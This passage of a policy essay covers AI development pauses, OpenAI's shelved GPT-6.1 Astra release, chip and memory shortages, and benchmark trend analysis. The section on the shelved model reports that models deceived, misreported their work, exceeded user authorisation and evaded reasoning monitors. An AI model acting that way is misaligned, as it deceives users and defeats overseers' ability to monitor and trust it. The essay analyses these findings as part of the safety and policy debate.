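This is close to the best case for a short delay. Training of the strongest models stopped while work on containing them sped up, so OpenAI got more safety work done before the next increase in capability. But containment is easier to improve in 11 days than alignment, and OpenAI would eventually have had to do much of this work to avoid further break-ins.

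### The model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it over safety concerns. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*, OpenAI treated this as a separate matter from the September halt and hoped to reuse the base model.

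IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers therefore waited between two and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned. Meanwhile, they could use GPT-6 Astra.

The delay didn't fully solve the problem that caused it. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Since OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, we can't tell from these results whether it was safer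 than the model it replaced.

No law required any of the company pauses, although Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. Shelving the release also had a commercial rationale, because a model that does unauthorised work and misreports it is a bad product for businesses, and one serious accident could cost its maker far more than a few weeks of sales. The August and September halts look like a greater sacrifice, because OpenAI stopped research that customers would never have seen. They are better evidence that a company will interrupt development when its own systems alarm it, but they give less indication of how it would respond to a danger that is still theoretical.

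While OpenAI paused, its rivals kept releasing models, and customers would have seen little slowdown in the best models available. Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, two months after Amodei had called on the industry to pace itself, though outside evaluators tested it first. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on one coding benchmark, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

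### What shortages do

Shortages of chips, power and memory have also constrained developers, though nobody imposed them to slow AI development. In February 2025 OpenAI ran short of chips and released GPT-4.5 to its highest-paying customers about a week before the rest. Later that year Microsoft's chief executive said the company had chips it couldn't plug in for lack of power. In August 2026 the newsletter theinnermostloop (2026) reported that Nvidia's biggest customers faced price rises of more than 15% on servers because of a boom in demand for memory.

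A company with a fixed budget that pays 15% more for each server can buy 13% fewer. If its compute would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold a year, that puts it about six weeks behind. In practice, companies can borrow more, charge customers more, take chips away from less profitable work, or use their chips more efficiently. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on a test of multi-step professional work at less than a third of the cost. An efficiency gain of that size would make up for a 15% price rise many times over, although nobody has shown that the shortage caused the gain.

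The frontier kept advancing at about 14 points a year through these shortages of chips and electricity. This suggests that developers can absorb a moderate, temporary rise in costs, so a modest compute tax might do little to slow them. It doesn't show that they could absorb a severe rise, and they may have advanced faster without the shortages.

Unlike a tax, a shortage also encourages suppliers to expand. When memory is scarce, its makers earn more and build more of it. The same newsletter mentions a $10 billion research centre that Micron, an American memory maker, is building in Idaho, and bonuses of around $400,000 at Samsung. A tax raises the price to buyers without paying suppliers to expand, so it should hold back capacity for longer. An export ban falls in between. It denies Chinese companies Nvidia's chips, but gives Chinese chipmakers a large market with less competition.

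### Did the frontier leave its trend?

AI progress seemed to slow in the summer of 2026 but was back on trend by early September. During that summer OpenAI interrupted its training and the government took Fable 5 offline. On 1 September the record was still the 162.5 that Fable 5 had set in June, while Epoch's trend line had reached 165.2. The gap was equivalent to more than two months of progress, and no record had stood so long since March 2025. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later and scored 166, slightly above the trend.

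The gap between the best model's score and Epoch's trend line was weak evidence of a slowdown. Epoch fits the line to models that set a record when they were released. Between records the best score stays the same while the line keeps rising, so the best score is often below the line. The gap was nearly four points just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when no pause was in effect.

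For mid-November 2026, the line predicts a score of about 168, with a 90% range from 165 to 174. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the index, so their scores must be at least Astra's 166, unless Epoch's recalculations have lowered all the scores. That puts them inside the range. Even scores well above the trend, or about two months behind it, would not clearly show that the pace had changed.

The pauses were far too small to detect this way. If every developer had stopped for the 11 days of OpenAI's September halt, the frontier would have ended up about 0.4 points lower. The bottom of the range for November is 3.6 points below the trend, so the frontier would have to fall about three months behind before the next record looked unusual. Even if some measure had halved the pace of AI progress on 1 September, new records would take more than six months to fall outside the range.

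Even a large change in the pace of AI development is hard to date. One Epoch AI analysis found that the pace almost doubled in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Epoch's later analysis instead divides the data at September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, but in October. These dates differ by months even though the analysts had long records to work with.

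Restrictions also take time to affect capabilities. Companies ordered the chips for the models of late 2026 long before those models appeared, and many of the research ideas behind them are older still. If investors became wary in October, or Texas blocked a data centre in August, the effect might appear in 2027 or 2028. By then, so much else would have changed that it would be hard to attribute the slowdown to either event.

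A measure could have worked even though the trend stayed steady. Suppose the automated research Amodei describes would have raised the pace to 20 points a year, but pauses, shortages and export controls together cut it by 6. The index would still show 14, and they would appear to have had no effect. A slowdown could also be wrongly credited to a new tax if researchers ran out of good ideas just as the tax began.

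Comparing companies is more informative than tracking a single trend, since a measure that hits only OpenAI should leave it behind Anthropic and Google. But those companies may gain OpenAI's customers, engineers and chips, in which case the comparison would overstate how much the measure slowed the frontier. Comparisons between Europe and America overstated the worldwide effect of GDPR in the same way, because investors moved from one to the other. The effect of a tax or a limit on data centres would probably show first in orders for chips and electricity, which should fall a year or more before progress on benchmarks slows.
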